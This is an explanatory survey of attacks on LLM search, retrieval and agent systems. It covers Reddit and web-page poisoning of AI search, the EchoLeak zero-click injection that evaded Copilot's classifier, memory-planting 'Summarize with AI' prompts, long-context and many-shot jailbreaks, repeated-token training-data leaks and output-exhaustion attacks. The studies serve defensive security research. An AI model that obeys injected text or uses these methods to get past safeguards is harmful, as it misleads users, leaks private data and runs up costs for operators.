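The snippet test assumes that the search engine would choose the attacker's sentence for its snippet, but it may well not if the sentence is in a comment far down a long thread. In a second test that didn't need this assumption, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, again using three pages per topic. The planted words made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of the text the agents retrieved, and the invented name appeared in 18.8% of Co-STORM's reports, 30.7% of STORM's and 18.3% of OmniThink's. These figures are probably a better guide to agents that read whole pages.

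Results varied widely by subject. When the altered snippet reached Co-STORM, the agent named the invented brunch restaurant 88.9% of the time and the invented cryptocurrency 30% of the time. STORM never named the cryptocurrency. The altered page rarely came up for questions about muscle-building and weight-loss supplements, perhaps because official health sites dominate those searches. In a separate test with 460 questions adapted from Reddit communities about supplements and similar substances, Co-STORM mentioned a made-up compound in 46 reports, or 10%.

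A current model might reject planted text more often than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but even a current model would have no training data about an invented restaurant. The simulation also left out moderators, who might delete a planted comment before a search engine indexes it. Zhang and colleagues did not attack the two commercial agents, because that would have meant posting false text on the live web, which they considered unethical.

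In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a Reddit spokesperson responded to the research by saying that the company had been detecting manipulated content for 20 years and would ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human runs them. They added that attempts to gain visibility in chatbots can backfire when users notice them. Reddit also says that its AI catches 25,000 spammy posts a day, according to The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI*, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many posts the AI misses. Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that moderators can hardly distinguish a planted restaurant tip from a real one, and that the problem is more for AI companies to solve.

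### Publishing on the live web: tests by researchers

Two other groups did publish invented but harmless content on the live web. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok and DeepSeek. They first recorded which sites each service tended to cite, then opened ordinary accounts on nine publishing platforms that the services favoured. On each platform they posted one article on each of three topics, 27 in all. Every article contained markers, distinctive phrases or numbers that had not appeared in the services' answers beforehand.

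The first topic was a concept the researchers made up, the second was an invented product, and the third was an opinion on a subject people already discuss online. The table covers the first seven days. Its percentages count only the services that cited one of the posts, starting from the day they first did so.

| Topic | Services that cited a post | Later answers that cited one | Later answers that contained a marker |
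|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Of the 1,004 answers collected that week, 17.5% cited a post and 7.5% contained a marker. ChatGPT and Google's AI search cited the posts about the invented concept, but not those on the other two topics. DeepSeek cited nothing. Perplexity cited the invented concept in 37.1% of later answers without repeating a marker. Citation rates alone would therefore exaggerate how much the posts changed what users read.

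Competition from other pages probably explains much of the difference between topics. Nobody else had written about the invented concept, while a question about which product to buy also brings up pages about real products. This fits the experiments in which adding correct passages made RAG poisoning much less successful.

The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In a further experiment, one article on a site that a service often cites had more effect than over 20 matched posts on sites it seldom cites. Forty posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog received no citations within a week. But good placement isn't hard to get, since 15 of the 22 publishing platforms that Liu and colleagues tested had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting.

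Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, studied data voids, which are search terms or questions for which little or no reliable text exists. They created 56 of them, for example by coining a term or giving an obsolete one a new meaning, and published one web page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro short questions containing those terms.

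The planted content, or a link to it, appeared in 31% of answers. The rate was 42.3% for pages on a long-established domain or on new sites that the researchers had manually submitted to Google. These figures imply that pages on new, unsubmitted sites almost never appeared. When a model cited or used the planted content, it added a warning only 26.8% of the time. Sceptical wording in the question lowered the success rate slightly, but the researchers found no evidence that the wording or the choice of model had a large effect.

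But the user has to type the attacker's term. Guerra and colleagues assume the attacker has already interested the user in it, perhaps by praising an invented supplement in a parents' forum. They didn't test whether the page would also influence the answer to a general question about which supplements are safe for children. It probably wouldn't, because so many other pages are available.

How a page is written also seems to affect whether ChatGPT retrieves it. On a separate set of difficult search questions, Guerra and colleagues compared relevant pages that ChatGPT retrieved with relevant pages it did not. The odds of retrieval were 2.26 times as high for pages that used accurate technical terms, and 2.11 times as high for pages with statistics near the top. Pages that repeated the search terms unnaturally often had 0.37 times the odds, although this estimate is imprecise. Keyword stuffing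 may therefore make retrieval less likely. These are correlations across existing pages, so they don't prove that adding statistics to a page would get it retrieved.

### Marketing and propaganda: manipulation in the wild

Marketers call their version of this generative engine optimization (GEO), after search engine optimization. Much of it is ordinary work on a company's own website, but covert forms, such as advertising that poses as an independent user's opinion, resemble poisoning.

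In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that the moderators of r/biohackers, a large Reddit community about supplements and experimental treatments, had banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said companies selling these products had been using the community to reach AI search engines. One moderator later told 404 Media about a thread, apparently from someone worried about cholesterol, in which the poster waited for comments to build up and then added a link to an app. The moderator believed the app's makers were behind the thread and had used bots for some of the comments. This is evidence that companies try to manipulate AI answers, but the moderators had no way to measure whether any answer changed.

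Liu and colleagues bought the service from a vendor for $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts across five public platforms. Within an hour, one AI search service had cited a post, and its answer contained markers that had been absent before the purchase. The vendor and the AI search service were real, but this was a single purchase on a subject with no competition. Promoting a client's mattress above established brands would be harder.

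Some evidence suggests that commercial efforts to influence AI answers have little effect. Companies often publish lists of the best products in their field and put themselves first. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that 83% of the AI answers citing such lists leave out the company that published them. These answers use the company's page but may recommend its competitors. Google's AI Overviews also cited such lists 38% less, which suggests that a search company can reduce the reach of a recognisable tactic.

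Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, reports that Google's spam policies now prohibit attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search, and uses research from Cornell Tech to argue that enforcement at the source is difficult. A short recommendation from an ordinary-looking Reddit account is harder to recognise as manipulation than a self-promoting list on a company's own website.

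Political propaganda can also reach AI answers. Guerra and colleagues cite work by Alyukov and others, who looked for Kremlin-linked disinformation sites in the answers of several popular language models. They attribute the sites' presence to data voids, where reliable sources are scarce, rather than to a flood of disinformation across the web. If this is right, a propagandist gains more from being the only source on an obscure claim than from publishing thousands of articles on a well-covered war. Reliable publishers could then reduce the problem by writing about obscure false claims, though they would risk drawing attention to them.

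### Assistants that search mail and files: the EchoLeak case

A workplace assistant searches an employee's mail and files to answer questions, so anyone who can send the employee an e-mail can add text to its knowledge base. Researchers at Aim Labs found and demonstrated a vulnerability of this kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could make Copilot leak data from its context by sending one specially written e-mail. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the recipient did not have to open a link or do anything else.

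The text in the e-mail worked as an instruction rather than a false fact. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack chained several bypasses to evade Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions and a measure that removed links. Neither defense addressed the underlying design. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, traces the flaw to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta", in which a system has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources and can send data out.

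The theft requires all three parts, so removing any one would prevent it. A workplace assistant is of little use without private data, and employees expect it to read messages from customers and suppliers, so restricting how data can leave is likely to inconvenience users the least. But this wouldn't stop an e-mail from changing the assistant's answer, because a false answer only has to reach the employee.

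Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The vulnerability had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild and that customers did not need to do anything further, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. EchoLeak shows that an outsider's message could get into a real product's context and past its filters, but it does not establish how often such messages would succeed.

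### Assistants that remember: attempts in the wild

Many assistants save facts and preferences from one conversation and use them in later ones. An attacker needs to get a false entry saved only once, because the assistant can use it later without retrieving the original page again.

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant instructions in the memory of AI assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the summary request the visitor expects, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant saves this instruction, it later treats it as the user's own preference. A filter that checks only retrieved documents would miss the instruction because it arrives in the user's message.

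Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this type from 31 companies, including health and financial services companies and one security vendor. All were real businesses, with no sign of criminal groups. Some prompts not only asked for trust but also tried to store whole paragraphs of advertising. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including CiteMET, a package that adds such buttons to a website. CiteMET's developer responded that the word "remember" was never intended to be coercive (de Wet, 2026, *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*).

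Microsoft counted prompts and did not report how many users clicked the buttons, how often the assistants saved the instruction or whether later recommendations changed. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce Copilot behaviour that people had reported earlier. Its example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

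The AgentPoison tests described earlier began with false entries already in memory, whereas Microsoft observed attempts to get such entries saved. No one has measured how often a real-world attempt leads to a saved entry, and then to a changed answer weeks later.

Trust in a source may also extend to text that the source didn't write. Microsoft notes that some of the websites in its sample have comment sections or forums. If an assistant has stored the whole site as authoritative, it may give a stranger's comment on it more weight than it otherwise would. An attacker could then benefit from a company's marketing without the company knowing.

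Poisoned memory is easier to remove than a poisoned web page, at least for someone who suspects it. Microsoft 365 Copilot lists its saved memories in the settings, where users can delete single entries or turn the feature off. But a person who clicked a summary button weeks ago has little reason to check them, and a recommendation for a real company with a professional website does not look suspicious.

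## How can the amount of text change what a model does?

A large amount of text can change a model's output even if the text contains no false claim or hidden instruction. It can push a developer's rules out of the input (displacement) or leave them there but weaken their influence (dilution). Thousands of copies of one word have also made models abandon the question they were answering (repetition). Displacement follows from simple arithmetic and depends mainly on software settings. The evidence on dilution is mixed, and most of the evidence on repetition comes from models current in 2023 and 2024.

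### Displacement: a worked example

Suppose an application uses a model with a context window of 8,192 tokens. The developer reserves 500 tokens for the answer and writes a 500-token system prompt. A user then pastes in 8,000 tokens of text.

- Space for input: 8,192 − 500 = 7,692 tokens
- Input supplied: 500 + 8,000 = 8,500 tokens
- Excess: 8,500 − 7,692 = 808 tokens

If the software makes room by deleting the oldest tokens, it removes the whole system prompt and the first 308 tokens of the user's text. The model receives only the remaining 7,692 tokens of the user's text. If the developer had reserved no tokens for the answer, the software would have deleted only 308 tokens, and the model would also have received the last 192 tokens of the system prompt, possibly starting in the middle of a rule.

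A longer system prompt doesn't help, because user text of at least 7,692 tokens fills the available space however long the system prompt is. A larger context window does help, since a user would need nearly a million tokens to fill a million-token window. But *Context window overflow*, a post from Amazon Web Services, points out that applications often work with less space than the model supports, because of interface limits or the developer's own settings.

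Displacement removes only what the developer put in the prompt, such as a rule to answer from the retrieved passages or to keep certain details confidential. It doesn't remove refusals the model learned in training, which are part of its weights, or change permissions that code enforces outside the model.

AWS illustrates displacement with a window of 20 tokens. As a long user message enters the window, the original instruction drops out one word at a time, and the model follows an instruction from the user instead. The illustration is correct for software that deletes the oldest tokens, but AWS wrongly describes every context window as working this way.

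AWS's two demonstrations with real prompts are also weak evidence. In one, a page of error messages comes before a false statement about an Amazon product, and the model repeats the statement. The prompt is far shorter than most context windows, so the false statement alone could explain the answer. In the other, 10,000 copies of a short string come before a request for other users' names. AWS presents the resulting table as sensitive information, but the names in it, such as John Doe and Jane Smith, look like placeholders that the model made up.

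### Which systems cut, refuse or summarise?

Software handles oversized input in several ways. The table draws on documentation and code from different suppliers, including OpenAI's API reference page *Cancel a response*, Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?*, Docker's *How to solve the context size issues with context packing* and Anthropic's *Understanding Claude error messages*. It also covers Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and LangChain, a library for building LLM applications.

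| Software | What happens when the text doesn't fit |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, default setting | The request fails with an error |
| OpenAI, automatic truncation | The interface drops items from the beginning of the conversation |
| Cohere, automatic truncation | The interface drops the least relevant retrieved documents and keeps the last few messages, or returns an error if those don't fit |
| Docker's example of a locally run model | The request fails with an error |
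| Anthropic's Claude app | The app summarises earlier messages for users on paid plans with code execution enabled, and an overlong message produces an error |
| Ollama, an older version | The program drops the oldest messages but is written to keep system messages and the latest message |
| LangChain, one option for text generation | The software removes the leftmost tokens |

In Docker's example, which is close to the worked example above, the software refused a prompt of 8,860 tokens because it exceeded the 8,192-token window, so the developer's rules were never at risk. When software refuses oversized input like this, those rules can be displaced only if a developer turns on truncation or writes code that trims the conversation.

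The LangChain option behaves as in the worked example. Its default limit is 2,048 tokens, which suggests that it dates from a time of much smaller models. Another LangChain setting controls how many prompt tokens to keep when the software has to discard some. Its default is zero, so a developer who leaves both settings unchanged has no protection for the system prompt.

Ollama's method protects the rules during a long conversation because it removes old messages whole but keeps system messages. It doesn't handle a single message longer than the window. The code always includes the latest message, whatever its length, so another part of the software has to reject or shorten it.

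Cohere's method can drop documents when space runs short, which seems sensible for a RAG system. However, it ranks them by relevance, and a poisoned passage is usually highly relevant to its target question. The method would therefore first drop legitimate passages that match the question less closely.

Displacement seems most likely in small systems that people run themselves. Ollama's *Context length* lists a default window of about 4,000 tokens on computers with less than 24 GiB of graphics memory, but recommends at least 64,000 for web search, agents and coding tools. A few long passages could fill the default window even without an attacker. The limit can also differ between programs that work together. In *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*, a discussion among users of the RAG application RAGFlow, a support reply says that setting the limit to 8,192 tokens in RAGFlow doesn't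 reliably change it in Ollama, which may keep using 4,096. The reply attributes truncated prompts and hallucinations to this mismatch.

Documentation doesn't always fully explain how truncation works, either. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested automatic truncation with GPT-5.2, which has a 400,000-token window. The interface counted one block of text as 136,958 tokens with truncation off and 72,002 with it on, although the whole block would have fitted in the window. When a user split a similar text into two blocks of about 68,000 tokens each, the interface cut nothing. The users concluded that the limit applies to single blocks. They measured only the token counts, so it's unclear which part of the text was removed.

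### Summaries as a substitute for deletion

Summarising keeps some trace of the older text, but a summary can omit a rule or carry over something an attacker wrote. What survives also depends on the implementation. OpenAI's compaction feature, for example, returns all the user's messages followed by a single item that stands for the rest of the conversation. Text that an attacker gets into a user message would therefore survive word for word, while a web page the model had read would not.

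Some evidence suggests that compressing text can weaken safety training. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested methods in which an encoder converts the input into a more compact internal form rather than a written summary. After compression, the models refused fewer harmful requests and still almost never refused safe ones. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the refusal rate of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from 42.88% to 31.54%. That model refused fewer than half the requests even without compression, so the result may not carry over to better-protected models. Written summaries could do better or worse.

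### Dilution: a toy calculation

Dilution could arise from attention, the step in which a language model combines information from the tokens in its context. The model gives each token a score s, converts the scores to positive weights, and divides each weight by the total:

share of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The shares always add up to 1, so each additional token reduces the share of the others. If one important token has a weight of 100 and n unimportant tokens each have a weight of 1, the important token's share is 100 / (100 + n).

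| Unimportant tokens (n) | Share of the important token |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% |

A modest increase in the important token's score can offset the dilution from a lot of extra text, because the weights are exponentials of the scores. A weight of 100 corresponds to a score of about 4.6. To keep a 50% share among 10,000 unimportant tokens, the important token would need a weight of 10,000, or a score of about 9.2, so doubling the score makes up for a hundredfold increase in the number of unimportant tokens.

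The calculation also leaves out most of what a real model does. Each layer of a model performs many attention calculations, and some may focus on the developer's instructions while others track grammar or recent words. Scores depend on the tokens' meaning and position, so irrelevant text may receive weights far below 1. Information from an early instruction can also pass into the model's internal representation of later tokens, so the instruction can affect the answer in more than one way. A refusal learned in training doesn't depend on any one token in the prompt.

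In *Overcoming State Inertia*, Liao (2025) attributes models' tendency to stick to outdated information in long conversations to dilution. As the history grows, a recent correction receives a smaller share of the attention. But Liao also tested whether models could recall a fact from the start of a conversation after 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens of unrelated text. The unmodified model and Liao's modified version each answered correctly in all 15 cases. A small share of attention was evidently enough for that task, so the toy calculation can't predict the length at which a model will fail.

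### Length and position in practice

Models get worse with long inputs, and the position of the text matters. In "Lost in the Middle" (2024), N. F. Liu and others found that models use information at the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle. Anthropic warns in its documentation of a decline with longer inputs, which it calls context rot, but also says Claude's tool selection is designed to stay reliable with more than 100,000 tokens of other material in the context.

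Long inputs could also be a security risk if they make a model more willing to do something harmful. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested for this using AgentHarm, a benchmark in which an agent has to complete harmful tasks with simulated tools. The benchmark's public test set has 44 basic tasks in eight categories, such as fraud and disinformation, and there are harmless tasks for comparison. The researchers used the easiest version of the tasks, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that failures would more likely come from the length of the input than from the difficulty of the task.

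They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding, either before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia text on a related subject, or descriptions of other tasks. The table shows how refusals of harmful tasks changed when random tokens followed the task.

| Model | Advertised window | Refusals as the padding grew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens, the longest padding it could handle |
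| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell slightly at first, then jumped near the limit of the window |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1,000,000 | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2,000,000 | Fell from about 80% at 200,000 tokens, by an unclear amount |

The size of the drop in Grok's refusal rate is unclear because the study's abstract and results section disagree. The abstract gives a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the results section describes it as half its original level, which would be about 40%.

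Grok refused less at that length but was not more dangerous, because it could hardly complete any tasks. Its score on harmless tasks fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original level. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the additional refusals. A model that can no longer follow its task may produce a reply that looks like a refusal, so a refusal rate on its own is a poor measure of safety in long contexts.

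Padding placed after the task did more damage than padding placed before it. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest this is because the model has to connect its actions to an instruction much earlier in the text. For GPT-4.1-nano, the damage also depended on the type of padding, not just the number of tokens. Fiction reduced its performance on harmful tasks the least, followed by related encyclopedia text and random tokens, while descriptions of other tasks reduced it the most.

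The study also separated immediate refusals from delayed ones, in which an agent calls at least one tool before refusing. Delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but that share grew as inputs got longer, especially for Grok. An agent that refuses to publish a false story may already have searched for material or sent a request to another service. A test that records only the final refusal would miss those actions.

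### Harmless text around a harmful request

The agents in Hadeliya and colleagues' study often became less capable before they could do more harm. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for shorter inputs that weaken refusals but leave the model able to carry out the request. They combined harmful requests with long, harmless passages that a language model had written on a related subject. The passages contained no instructions or answers to the request.

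The researchers used 80 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviour, and a trained classifier to judge whether each response fulfilled the request. They compared their method with many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and others at Anthropic described in 2024. That attack fills the context with many examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, so that the model continues the pattern.

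The next table shows the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled.

| Model | Request alone | With long harmless text | With many harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |

Long harmless text more than doubled the share of requests Llama fulfilled and had a clear effect on Qwen. For Gemini, the only commercial model in the main comparison, the increase was about five of the 80 requests. Mistral refused less often than it did with no attack, but it also fulfilled slightly fewer requests. Shah and colleagues count Mistral among the successes because their method beat the other attacks, though all of the attacks did worse than asking directly.

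The many-shot results are just as uneven. The examples greatly increased harmful responses from Llama and Gemini, made no real difference to Qwen, and reduced Mistral's rate to about a fifth of its previous level. These are one group's results with an attack that others designed, so they don't establish how effective the original was. The attack depends on the content of the added text as well as its quantity. The text consists of harmful exchanges, which an input filter can recognise more easily than harmless passages.

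In a control experiment, Shah and colleagues found that adding irrelevant web page code to requests weakened Llama's safety much less than adding related passages did. This casts doubt on their conclusion that the length of the context is itself a main cause of weaker safety. They suggest that related text draws attention away from the harmful request, whereas the model largely ignores unrelated text. If so, an attacker couldn't get the same effect with just any large document.

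The position of the request also mattered. With inputs of about 20,000 tokens, Llama and Qwen fulfilled the most requests when the request came before the long text, and Llama's rate fell steadily as the request moved towards the end. A browser agent based on GPT-4o also complied more often when the harmful goal came first. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend that developers place the user's goal at the end of the prompt. This is easy, and Hadeliya and colleagues' agents performed better when the task came after the padding.

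The two studies seem to conflict, because one found more harmful output with long inputs and the other mostly found less. Differences in input length may explain much of this. At around 20,000 tokens, a model may refuse less often and still be able to do the task, while at 100,000 or more it may fail at everything. DeepSeek-V3.1's results fit this explanation, since its scores on harmful tasks rose slightly with up to 50,000 tokens of padding. But the studies also used different models, tasks and types of text, so the explanation is still a guess.

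### Contrary evidence and newer models

Some models keep refusing a request no matter how much text surrounds it. GPT-5 did so in tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, but they accessed it through an outside provider and could not rule out that the provider's filters contributed to the refusals.

Liao tried a more direct attack, adding over 3,200 tokens of false updates, such as a claim that the safety rules no longer applied, to weaken the system prompt's influence before making a harmful request. Liao's method includes a shield that protects this influence, but the model responded safely with the shield on or off. Liao infers that the safety rules exist in both the prompt and the model's weights, so diluting the prompt doesn't remove them.

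That inference is plausible, but the test had only three cases, and 3,200 tokens is short by current standards. If the model was Phi-3.5-mini, the main one in the study, the system prompt was never at risk of being pushed out of its 128,000-token context window. The result is evidence only that a moderate amount of added text doesn't automatically make a model stop refusing.

Whether a harmful request is stated openly may matter more than the length of the text. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had received extra safety training. Both were safe in every case where a long context contained the harmful request directly, but they were less reliable when they had to infer the harmful goal from scattered fragments. The extra training also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 1.6%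 in the original model to 41.2% and 36.4% in the safer versions.

Recent open models can also become less safe over long conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), an adversarial user kept talking to models that had at first refused harmful requests, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 4. The share of safe responses fell from nearly 100% in the opening turns to roughly 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation. One version of Gemma 4 fell to 15%, the lowest rate in the study.

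The user's messages generally became safer as these conversations went on, yet the model's responses continued to get worse. If the model had reacted only to the latest message, its responses should have improved, so the earlier conversation probably had some influence. The earlier turns contained hostile requests, partial concessions and unsafe answers, so they resemble many-shot jailbreaking more than neutral padding. The study acknowledges that accumulated context may not be the only cause. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to replace the earlier turns with the same number of harmless tokens.

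None of these experiments included the leading closed models of late 2026. GPT-5 was the most capable closed model tested, and its refusals held up best, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

### Repetition: the experiments of 2023 and 2024

Repeating one token thousands of times in a user's input could once make OpenAI's models disregard the developer's instructions. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes experiments that Dropbox, a file-storage company, ran to check the security of its own AI features. In April 2023, Dropbox found that long runs of repeated characters had this effect, and by October its researchers had traced it to repeated tokens.

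In one test, researchers placed 16,000 copies of a common word between two simple questions and sent the text to a version of GPT-3.5 with a 16,000-token context window. The model ignored the first question and repeated a single sentence until it ran out of space. In another test, they placed 3,500 copies of a different word before a question about the context the model had received, and the model responded with an invented passage about dog health.

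The first test nearly filled the context window, so the length of the text may have contributed to the effect along with repetition. Breitenbach and Wood don't report a comparison with 16,000 tokens of varied text, which would show how much length contributed. The second test used far fewer tokens, so repetition is the more likely explanation for its result.

In November 2023, Nasr, Carlini and others showed that repetition could also expose training data. According to Breitenbach and Wood's summary, repeated single tokens made the model "diverge", meaning it stopped behaving like a chatbot and went back to simply continuing text. Some of the text it then produced, including personal information, was memorised from its training data. An attacker could put the repetitions in the input or ask the model to repeat a word endlessly.

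Leaking training data is a different kind of harm from giving a wrong answer, because it can affect people who never used the application. The attacker doesn't need to know what the model has memorised, but can't easily choose what comes out, so the attack is a poor way to look for a particular secret.

After OpenAI began blocking repeated single tokens, Dropbox found that repeated two-token phrases still worked. In January 2024, 2,048 copies of one such phrase made GPT-3.5 reproduce parts of the public documentation for a programming tool. Four sentences of the output contained passages of 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens that matched the documentation, too much to be a coincidence. GPT-4 sometimes responded to 12,000 copies of another phrase with a passage from the Book of Genesis. The experiments showed that the models could leak memorised text, though the text in Dropbox's examples was already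 public. OpenAI extended its filter to these phrases later that month.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because they involved models several generations old, and OpenAI confirmed and patched the weakness. Breitenbach and Wood warned that the attack also worked on many popular open models, whose users would have to add their own protection. An organisation that still runs a model from that period can't rely on OpenAI's filters.

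Repeating a claim across several planted documents, as PoisonedRAG does, works partly by pushing legitimate passages out of the top five retrieved results. It doesn't make the model diverge.

### Padding tokens that should have no effect

Tokens that carry no meaning can also change a model's output. When software processes requests of different lengths together, it often adds padding tokens to the shorter ones to make them all the same length. A mask marks the tokens the model should ignore. If a programmer leaves out the mask or sets it incorrectly, the model processes the padding as if it were part of the request.

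Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, deliberately reproduced this mistake in ten open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They added up to 128 unmasked padding tokens before each prompt and measured the quality, bias and safety of the responses.

Response quality fell sharply with four or more padding tokens in both Llama 2 models and the smallest first-generation Qwen model. When asked whether it was human, Llama 2 7B gave a normal answer with four padding tokens, an empty one with eight and gibberish with 16. Padding affected newer Llama models less and the Gemma models hardly at all. Bias also changed, but in no consistent direction. Llama 3.1 8B showed less bias about age as padding increased, while its bias about physical appearance grew in some contexts and then declined.

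Llama 3.1 8B refused most of 200 harmful requests with fewer than 32 padding tokens added, but gave harmful responses to 77.5% of them with 128 added. The long-context experiments used tens of thousands of tokens, so dilution is unlikely to explain a failure at 128. The model had learned to work with masked padding, and a long run of unmasked padding was probably unlike anything in its training.

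An ordinary user can't normally cause this error, because it requires a fault in the software that runs the model. Once the fault exists, though, one person's long request could trigger the error in someone else's short one, because the longest request in a batch determines how much padding the others get. Himelstein and colleagues did not test this as an attack. The same question might also get different answers depending on which requests the server processed with it, which would make the model's behaviour hard to reproduce.

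## How do oversized inputs exhaust a service, and how can they be caught?

An exhaustion attack can slow a service or run up its bill without changing any answer. Software can catch an oversized input by counting its tokens before the request reaches the model. But a very short input can use just as many resources if it triggers a long output, so an application also needs limits on output, time and spending.

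### What a request costs

OpenAI multiplies the number of tokens in each category by the price for that category and adds up the results:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's top model, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Claude Fable 5.2, according to Willison (2026) in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. Above 272,000 tokens, the input price still doubles and the output price rises by half, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). The table applies these prices to four requests without cached input, which is text the provider has already processed for an earlier request.

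| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG question | 5,000 | 500 | $0.06 |
| Very long input, short answer | 300,000 | 500 | $4.83 |
| Short question, longest possible output | 100 | 128,000 | $5.12 |
| Longest possible input and output | 922,000 | 128,000 | $22.43 |

A 100-token question can cost more than a document of about 750 pages. The output includes reasoning tokens, which many models generate before answering and which providers charge for even when they hide them from the user. Willison gave Astra the same short drawing request at several effort settings. It cost 11.55 cents at high effort and 88.71 cents, the price of about 22,000 output tokens, at the maximum.

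*ThinkTrap* (2025) explains that computation, memory use and delay also grow roughly in proportion to output length, because a model needs a full pass through its network for each output token. The model can process input tokens in parallel, which is much faster per token. However, standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so ten times as much text requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. On shared hardware, one long request can delay other users' requests.

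The person who sends an expensive request often doesn't pay for it. Many chatbots are free or charge a flat subscription, while the company behind the application pays for each token.

### Short inputs with long outputs

Before chatbots were common, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, searched for inputs that made neural networks use as much time or energy as possible without making the inputs longer. Their black-box method, which needs no access to the model's parameters, sends a set of inputs, measures the response times, and evolves new inputs from the results.

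Attackers can exploit the fact that texts of equal length can contain very different numbers of tokens. "Athazagoraphobia", a 16-letter word, becomes four tokens with a common English vocabulary. A single typing mistake raises this to seven, and a 16-character string of alternating letters and slashes becomes 16 tokens. Attackers can also exploit the way a translation model keeps generating until it produces an end-of-sentence token, so an unusual input can lead to a very long output.

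Sponge examples often increased the energy use and delay of language models by a factor of 30. In a test on Microsoft's Azure translator, a 50-character input raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. This 6,000-fold increase was so large mainly because the normal response was so fast, and six seconds would be unremarkable for a current reasoning model.

In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood sent a version of GPT-4 an eight-token request to repeat a two-word phrase forever. The request kept the model busy for at least ten minutes, and the connection timed out before it finished. When they streamed the output, they received over 10,700 tokens in ten minutes, about 18 per second. At that rate, filling the model's 32,000-token window would have taken about half an hour.

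Breitenbach and Wood couldn't tell whether the model kept working after the connection closed, and a timeout saves money only if it stops the model. OpenAI later added a timeout on its own servers, with a message advising developers to lower their output limit, but it did not confirm that the slow requests were a bug.

Later attacks use less obvious inputs. *ReasoningBomb* produces questions that make reasoning models generate extremely long chains of thought. The questions drew an average of 18,759 output tokens, six to seven times as many as ordinary questions, according to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026). At Astra's prices, that is about 75 cents per question. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) covers prompts that delay the token a model uses to end its answer, and notes that an attack can exhaust a service without making its answers less accurate.

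The person who submits the resource-draining text may also be the victim. *Chatter Attack* (2026), which lengthens the output by adding an optimised prefix to a request, points out that such text could reach a legitimate user through a polluted document, a code repository or an untrustworthy service that relays requests to the model.

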